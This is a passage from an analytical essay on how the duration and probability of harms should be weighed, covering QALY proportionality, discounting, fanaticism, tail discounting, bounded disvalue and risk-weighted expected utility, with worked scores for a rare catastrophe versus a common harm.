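Health economists assume proportionality whenever they count quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). The standard method multiplies the time spent in a health state by a weight for its quality. Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, list the conditions under which this product matches people's preferences. The weight must not depend on how long the state lasts. People must be willing to give up the same proportion of their remaining life for a given improvement in health, whether they have five years left or fifty. They must also be neutral about risks to the length of life, so that one extra year for sure is worth as much as a coin toss between no extra years and two.

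Few people meet the last condition. In *Valuing Health Risks*, Hammitt reports a French survey of 1,024 people in which 23% were risk-neutral about length of life, 14% were risk-averse and 16% were risk-seeking. The other 47% fitted none of these descriptions. In an American survey of 865 people, nobody was consistently risk-neutral. Hammitt considers the QALY conditions reasonable on average but often violated. Proportionality is therefore a defensible compromise for a large group whose members deviate in both directions, but it describes most individuals poorly.

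People's willingness to pay suggests a much larger departure. Hammitt and Haninger asked Americans how much they would pay to reduce their risk of various illnesses. Making an illness ten times longer raised the amount by only about 30%, both for food poisoning lasting a few days and for chronic disease. Trouble with numbers may explain some of this. Standard theory implies that payments for small risk reductions should be nearly proportional to the size of the reduction, and in the food poisoning survey they rose by less than that. But in the chronic disease survey, payments did rise in proportion to the risk reduction, and duration still made little difference.

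If we took these answers literally, a healthy year would be worth $24.8 million when gained by avoiding one day of mild illness, and $66,200 when gained by avoiding 40 years of severe illness. A health service that followed these values would spend most of its money on trivial complaints. The surveys are good evidence that people give little thought to duration when they decide what to pay, but weak evidence that duration matters so little.

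### A square-root scale

A moderate departure from proportionality is enough to change the ranking. Suppose that disvalue grows with the square root of duration. Per unit of severity, the first year then adds 1 unit, the hundredth adds 0.05 and the ten-thousandth adds 0.005. With a constant hazard λ, the average of √T is 0.886/√λ, so the scores are

common harm: 0.2 × 0.886 × √10 = 0.56

catastrophe: 0.01 × 0.886 × (0.9 × √50 + 0.1 × √10,000) = 0.145.

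The common harm is now almost four times worse, even though the low-hazard case still supplies 61% of the catastrophe's score. If the catastrophe's hazard were known, its expected duration would have to be 4,000 years, instead of 200, to match the common harm.

Other powers of duration give very different results:

| Disvalue grows with duration to the power | Catastrophe | Common harm |
|---|---|---|
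| 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.145 | 0.56 |
| 0.74 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 10.45 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1,334 | 8.4 |

Only comparisons within a row mean anything, because each power is a different scale. The ranking changes at a power of about 0.74.

The square root also changes how we should treat risk. It makes 50 years of suffering for certain ten times as bad as a 1% chance of 5,000 years, instead of equally bad. Anyone who adopts this scale should therefore be willing to accept a longer expected period of suffering in exchange for a better chance of none.

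### Maximal endurable time

Evidence also suggests that suffering can be more than twice as bad when it lasts twice as long. Some people would rather live for a short time in a poor state of health than die at once, but would rather die than stay in it for long. Health economists call the turning point the maximal endurable time. This pattern conflicts with the QALY model, in which extra time in a given state is either always good or always bad.

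*Testing non-monotonicity in health preferences* (Abellan-Perpiñan, Martinez-Perez and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 90 economics students in Murcia. The students compared 0, 13, 24, 38 and 57 years in each of seven states, ranging from moderate anxiety to lying in bed in extreme pain. 48% of them showed a maximal endurable time for at least one state when choosing between pairs of durations, and 71% did when ranking all five. The pattern was most common for states of middling severity, since the worst states seemed worse than death from the start and the mildest didn't seem worse than death at any duration.

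Other studies support this. Stalmeier, Lamers and colleagues (2007), in *On the assessment of preferences for health and duration*, found that people valued moderate and severe states less as the duration increased. In the Australian interviews reported in *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states*, almost half the participants showed a maximal endurable time, which for very poor health was between three months and two years. But Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which the most common violation was the reverse, with short periods seeming worse than death and long ones better than death.

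They also explain why a popular method, the time trade-off, might hide the effect. A researcher asks how many years in full health would be as good as, say, 20 years in a poor state. Many people seem to answer with a fixed fraction of whatever number they hear, which makes their preferences look proportional to duration. When asked directly, the same people may prefer the shorter of two periods in that state. Time trade-off answers are therefore weaker evidence for proportionality than they seem.

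Adaptation could have the opposite effect. According to Hammitt, people with an impairment often report that it is less bad than others imagine, perhaps because they have got used to it. But experience doesn't always make a long illness seem milder. When Weyler and Gandjour (2011) presented a description of depression to 159 people in Germany, those with a history of depression showed a maximal endurable time more often than those without.

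With adaptation, the common harm ranks higher than the catastrophe only if the severity of both eventually falls below about a tenth of its starting level. If severity instead falls towards half its starting level, with the remaining gap shrinking by about 10% a year, the catastrophe scores 5.3 and the common harm 1.5. Partial adaptation differs from the square-root scale because the disvalue of each later year settles at a lower level, while on the square-root scale it keeps shrinking towards zero.

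### Whose duration?

All these studies are about one person's life, and the longest period in any of them is a lifetime. No victim of a 10,000-year catastrophe would suffer for 10,000 years. Someone born in its nine-thousandth year would not have spent the earlier centuries getting used to it or being worn down by it.

Suppose the square root applies to each person's suffering separately, and a new group of victims replaces the old one every 50 years. The disvalue of each group's suffering then grows with the square root of how long that group suffers, and we add the results for successive groups. The catastrophe scores 1.49 and the common harm still scores 0.56, so the catastrophe ranks higher again. The catastrophe's earlier score of 0.145 depends on applying the square root to the catastrophe as a whole, as if later generations mattered less because earlier ones had already suffered.

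The same point limits the opposite argument, that longer harms are disproportionately worse. Even if 40 years of pain is more than twice as bad for someone as 20, it doesn't follow that 400 years of oppression is more than twice as bad as 200. Once a catastrophe has outlasted several lifetimes, its total harm should grow roughly in proportion to its duration, unless its length makes life better or worse for the people born into it.

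### Discounting later years

People who accept all this may still give less weight to suffering because it comes later. With a discount rate of ρ a year, an outcome that lasts T years counts as

(1 − e^(−ρT)) / ρ

years. At 1%, this can't exceed 100 years, however long the outcome lasts. *New findings from the time trade-off for income approach to elicit willingness* makes the general observation that discounting the future gives each additional year less value than the one before, as a power below 1 does.

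Averaging over a constant hazard gives an expected duration of 1/(λ + ρ), so discounting from the start of the outcome has the same effect on its score as an added hazard. At a rate of 1%,

catastrophe: 0.01 × (0.9 / 0.03 + 0.1 / 0.0101) = 0.40

common harm: 0.2 × 1 / 0.11 = 1.82.

At this rate, the catastrophe would score only 1 even if it were certain to last forever, so no evidence about its duration could put it above the common harm. The ranking changes at a discount rate of about 0.05% a year, far below the rates economists normally use for money.

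Unlike a hazard, though, which is a chance that the catastrophe ends and there are no more victims, a discount rate gives less weight to later victims who still suffer. At 1% a year, someone tortured 500 years from now counts for less than a hundredth of someone tortured today. The opposing view is that a year of suffering is equally bad whenever it happens, because the date doesn't change what the victim feels. The chance that later victims will never exist is a reason to include a background hazard, but discounting for it as well would count it twice.

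Discounting also applies from today, while a hazard of ending applies only once the outcome has begun. If the catastrophe would begin in 100 years and the common harm now, a 1% annual discount rate would cut the catastrophe's score by a further 63%, to 0.15.

Someone unsure whether the right discount rate is 1% or zero might average the scores, as one would for two possible hazards. If the two rates are equally likely to be right, the catastrophe scores 5.4 and the common harm 1.9. The undiscounted scores then determine the ranking, much as the low-hazard case did. Averaging is less clearly right here than it is for hazards, because a discount rate is a judgement about what matters and there may be no common scale for comparing such judgements.

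### The charge of fanaticism

One can also count every year fully but object to giving tiny probabilities so much influence. If there is no limit to how bad outcomes can be, expected disvalue implies that, for any certain harm, a one in a trillion trillion chance of some sufficiently bad outcome is worse. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, treats the corresponding claim about goods as an apparent counterexample to expected value theory, since the theory favours actions that almost certainly won't work over a certain, moderate benefit. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, thinks many people will find fanaticism about avoiding terrible outcomes less strange than fanaticism about pursuing wonderful ones.

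Avoiding fanaticism is harder than it seems. *Tiny probabilities of great value* gives a version of a paradox devised by the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. Someone repeatedly offers you ten times as many years of happy life in return for cutting your chance of getting them by 0.1%. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them you will almost certainly die at once, with less than one chance in 10^21 of an unimaginably long life.

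For harms, the series starts with a guaranteed year of suffering. A 99.9% chance of ten years is worse, a 99.8% chance of a hundred years is worse still, and so on. Someone who agrees at every step must conclude that the last prospect, which will almost certainly involve no suffering, is worse than the guaranteed year. One can accept this conclusion, insist that at some step a slight fall in probability outweighs any increase in duration, or deny that if B is worse than A, and C is worse than B, then C is worse than A.

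A limit on duration stops the series without changing the decision rule. If the annual chance of a bad outcome ending can't be below 0.0001, its expected duration can increase tenfold only four times, from one year to 10,000, and its probability is still 99.6% after the last step. The paradox arises only if outcomes can keep getting worse without limit, through duration or severity. Fanaticism is therefore a problem for people who think there is no such limit, or who aren't sure.

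In *In defence of fanaticism*, Wilkinson argues that accepting fanaticism is better than rejecting it. According to the Global Priorities Institute's summary, a theory that rejects fanaticism must either refuse some very favourable trades or allow a series of improvements to leave people worse off. It must also either treat high-stakes and low-stakes choices inconsistently or react absurdly to tiny changes in probability. Rejecting fanaticism would also make our choices depend on what we believe about distant events we can't affect, and we may have to accept judgements we know we would reject if we learned more.

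Tarsney has a strong argument on the other side, which uses prospects with infinite expected disvalue. In a version for harms, suppose you face a catastrophe that is certain to end but whose expected duration is infinite. A second, independent catastrophe has the same odds of lasting any given length of time. You will learn how long the second would last, and may then swap yours for it if you accept one extra year. The duration you learn will be finite, so someone who minimizes expected disvalue will always swap. But always swapping is certain to leave you with the same odds you started with, plus an extra year. This argument doesn't apply to the two-rate version, because its expected duration is only 1,045 years.

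### Ignoring small probabilities

The simplest way to avoid fanaticism is to treat very improbable outcomes as impossible. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested something like this in 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has recently defended it. Petra Kosonen has examined which version is most plausible, but has also shown that people who ignore small probabilities can accept a series of trades that is certain to leave them worse off.

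Any cut-off seems arbitrary. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* raises the question of whether the limit should be one in a million, a billion or a trillion. A worse problem is deciding what the cut-off applies to. Suppose we ignore every outcome with a probability below 1 in 50,000. The catastrophe, at 1 in 10,000, stays in and keeps its full score of 10.45. If we list its two cases separately, which changes only how we describe the catastrophe, the high-hazard case stays in but the low-hazard case, at 1 in 100,000, drops out. The score then falls to 0.45, and the common harm ranks higher.

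We could divide the catastrophe further. If it could begin in any of ten countries with equal probability, each version has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the whole catastrophe drops out of the calculation. Even the common harm drops out if we distinguish enough versions of it, for example by the hour at which it starts. The Center for Reducing Suffering makes a related argument for taking s-risks seriously, which is that vast suffering could come about in many independent ways, so the chance that at least one happens may be substantial even if each is very unlikely.

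A better rule caps the worst outcomes instead of deleting improbable ones. We rank all outcomes by how bad they are, take the worst ones up to a chosen total probability, and treat each as only as bad as the mildest of them. The result doesn't depend on how we divide the outcomes. Tarsney calls this tail discounting and considers it more promising than ignoring individual outcomes.

If the chosen total is 1 in 100,000, the same as the probability of the low-hazard case, the cap applies to the longest tenth of the catastrophe's runs, those lasting more than about 290 years. Each of these then counts as 290 years. The catastrophe's expected duration falls to 73 years and its score to 0.73. The common harm keeps its score of 2, since the cap affects only its runs of more than 99 years.

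| Rule | Catastrophe | Common harm |
|---|---|---|
| Count everything | 10.45 | 2 |
| Ignore outcomes below 1 in 50,000, with the catastrophe as one outcome | 10.45 | 2 |
| The same, with its two cases listed separately | 0.45 | 2 |
| Cap the worst 1 in 100,000 | 0.73 | 2 |
| Cap the worst 1 in a million | 9.45 | 2 |

The cap solves the problem of description, but the choice of number is still arbitrary. The two harms rank equally if we cap the worst 1 in 118,000, so choosing 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 120,000 reverses the ranking, and nobody could have a good reason to choose one over the other. Wilkinson objects to this kind of sensitivity to tiny changes in probability.

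### Small changes to a large probability

Capping also fails to stop fanaticism in what Tarsney considers the more realistic case. People who work to prevent disasters usually face a substantial existing risk that they can change slightly, and rarely a choice between certain safety and a tiny risk.

Suppose the catastrophe had a 10% chance of beginning, and some measure would lower that chance by 1 in 10,000, to 9.99%. Capping the worst 1 in 100,000 outcomes now affects only runs of more than 69,000 years. The measure saves 10.45 units with or without the cap, the same as completely preventing the catastrophe in the original example. People who object to letting a chance of 1 in 10,000 dominate their decisions will probably object here too, but the cap doesn't address their objection.

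They could refuse to let small differences in probability outweigh a sure improvement, whatever the stakes. Tarsney shows that they could then accept a series of trades, each as an improvement, that together change nothing. Imagine 100 equally likely states of the world, with a harm that lasts 200 years in each. A trade shortens the harm by one year in every state, then lengthens it by 100 years in one of them. Someone who always prefers a sure improvement to avoiding a 1% risk accepts this trade, and then accepts the same trade for each of the other states in turn. After 100 trades, the harm has been shortened by a total of 100 years and lengthened by 100 years in every state, so it lasts 200 years again.

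A smaller threshold makes the circle of trades longer. If the threshold is one in a million, it takes a million trades to get back to the start. The extra length makes the inconsistency hard to exploit in practice but doesn't remove it.

### Bounded disvalue

Economists often avoid fanaticism by assuming that utility has limits. The equivalent for harms is a maximum disvalue, B, which outcomes approach but never reach. One simple formula counts an outcome of ordinary disvalue D as

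B × (1 − e^(−D/B)).

Small harms keep almost their full disvalue, and very large ones all count as slightly less than the bound B. For an outcome of severity s with a constant hazard λ, the expected score is p × s / (λ + s/B). The bound therefore works like a discount rate of s/B, which is higher for more severe outcomes.

With B at 100,000, this adds 0.001 to the catastrophe's hazard and 0.00001 to the common harm's. The catastrophe then scores 1.34, and the common harm still scores 2. The two rank equally when B is about 185,000, which is the ordinary disvalue of 1,850 years of the catastrophe.

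One drawback of the bounded formula is that it favours reckless gambles when things are already very bad. Suppose B is 185,000 and a catastrophe is certain to last 10,000 years if nobody acts. A plan has a 1% chance of ending it at once and a 99% chance of doubling its length. The formula favours the plan, because the disvalue of 10,000 years is already close to the maximum, so another 10,000 add almost nothing.

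A second problem is that the bounded formula can favour a policy that is worse for everyone at risk. Suppose that under one policy, 1,000 towns each have an independent 1% chance of a harm with a disvalue of 1,000. Under another, each town has a 5% chance of the same harm, but either all of them suffer it or none do. Each town is five times as likely to suffer under the second policy, and the expected disvalue is five times as high. The bounded formula gives 9,709 for the first policy and 9,208 for the second, so it favours the second.

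Tarsney doesn't regard such conflicts as decisive, because he thinks it can be reasonable to care about the overall outcome as well as each individual's prospects. In his example, humanity must choose between two designs for a ship that could save it from extinction, each equally likely to work. The first works only if the universe is full of other civilisations, and the second only if it is otherwise empty. Everyone's prospects are the same under both designs, but it seems reasonable to prefer the second, which makes it far less likely that the universe ends up with no civilisation. The example supports some concern for overall outcomes, but it is harder to use it to defend a fivefold increase in everyone's risk.

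He concludes that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks. A person may bound their utilities or leave some comparisons open, but may not be fanatical without limit or ignore every small difference in probability. In the running example, two reasonable people could therefore agree on all the probabilities and durations and still rank the harms differently.

### Extra weight for bad outcomes

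Decision theories that account for risk don't always give small probabilities less weight. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed the best-known example, risk-weighted expected utility theory. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, explains it with a birdwatcher choosing between a reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species and one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Each new species gives her equal pleasure, so the second reserve has the higher expected utility, but it seems reasonable for her to choose the first.

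In Buchak's theory, an outcome's weight depends on its rank as well as its probability. A function R, which rises from 0 to 1, describes the person's attitude to risk. The weight of an outcome is R(the chance of doing at least that well) minus R(the chance of doing better). If R(x) = x, the weights are the ordinary probabilities. If R(x) = x^1.5, bad outcomes get more weight and good ones less. An even chance of 100 species is then worth the same as about 35 species for certain.

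Pettigrew applies this to the future of humanity. In his model, a long happy future has a probability of 1 in 100,000, and a long miserable one, which is as bad as the other is good, has a probability of 1 in 10 million. By expected utility, reducing the risk of extinction is clearly worthwhile. With an exponent of about 1.5, the ranking reverses, and hastening extinction comes out better than preventing it. The weight of the happy future falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, while the weight of the miserable one rises only to 1.5 in 10 million, so most of the reversal comes from giving less weight to the good outcome. Pettigrew doesn't endorse hastening extinction, and notes that many will see this result as a reason to reject the moral assumptions behind it.

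The same attitude to risk makes little difference in the running example, because it has no good outcomes to shrink. In the two-rate version, facing only the catastrophe scores 15.7 and facing only the common harm scores 2.9, so the catastrophe is 5.4 times as bad, compared with 5.2 times under ordinary expected disvalue. If the catastrophe's hazard is known to be 0.02, it still ranks far below the common harm.

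Other risk functions give rare disasters very different weights. Under R(x) = 1 − √(1 − x), an even chance of 100 species is worth 29 certain ones, not far from 35, but a disaster with a probability of 1 in 10,000 gets a weight of 1 in 100. Even with a known hazard of 0.02, the catastrophe scores 100 and the common harm 8.9. Two people could bet almost alike on coin tosses but disagree about rare catastrophes by a factor of more than a hundred. Knowing that someone is risk-averse in everyday choices therefore doesn't settle how they should rank these two harms.

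Most victims of a catastrophe are not the people who decide what to do about it, which raises the question of whose attitude to risk should count. Buchak proposes that when we choose for someone whose attitude we don't know, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is reasonable. Pettigrew thinks this goes too far, because a one-in-a-million chance that someone is extremely cautious would then determine the choice. He would instead give cautious attitudes more weight than their share of the population when a choice could seriously harm people. Either principle could favour preventing the catastrophe, but only if cautious people give rare disasters much more weight than their probability alone would give them.

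### Uncertainty about the rest of the world

Tarsney argues that, in practice, these theories must often rank options the same way expected value does, because we are uncertain about parts of the world we can't affect.

His argument relies on stochastic dominance. For harms, this principle requires us to prefer option A to option B if A is no more likely than B to result in at least a given amount of disvalue, whatever the amount, and is less likely to for some amounts. Most decision theories satisfy this principle, including bounded utility, risk-weighted utility and suitable forms of tail discounting. It usually can't rank a sure small gain against a small chance of a large one, because each option does better at some levels of disvalue.

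That can change when we also count the disvalue we can't affect. Suppose this background disvalue might lie anywhere in a range 200,000 units wide. Preventing 2 units for certain lowers the chance that the world's total exceeds a given level by about 2 in 200,000, or 1 in 100,000. A 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing something enormous lowers it by a similar amount. If the range is wider, the sure gain makes less difference, and the long shot can do at least as well at every level. Tarsney finds that if the background distribution has heavy tails, a long shot with enormous stakes dominates roughly when its probability exceeds the sure gain divided by the width of the middle half of that distribution.

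In the low-hazard case, where the probability is 1 in 100,000, the middle half of the range would need to be more than about 200,000 units wide. Tarsney thinks real uncertainty is far greater. Nobody knows how many animals have ever lived, or whether their lives were good or bad overall, and he estimates that this and similar doubts amount to at least billions of human lives. If a unit of disvalue is roughly comparable to a human life, the range is easily wide enough, and even people who reject fanaticism should rank the catastrophe higher.

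If the probability is small enough, stochastic dominance no longer applies, however high the stakes. Tarsney's example is the tiny chance that you are carrying an unknown pathogen that could kill everyone. Maximizing expected value might require you to wear protective equipment for the rest of your life, but stochastic dominance doesn't. Ironically, the argument also makes the choice depend on distant events that nobody can affect, which Wilkinson counts as a drawback of rejecting fanaticism.

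The argument also starts from a given scale of disvalue and assumes that everyone's welfare counts equally and can be added together. It doesn't show that a catastrophe's later years should count in full. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the expected disvalue is 0.40 for the catastrophe and 1.82 for the common harm, so the common harm would still rank as worse even if the argument restored the ranking by expected disvalue.
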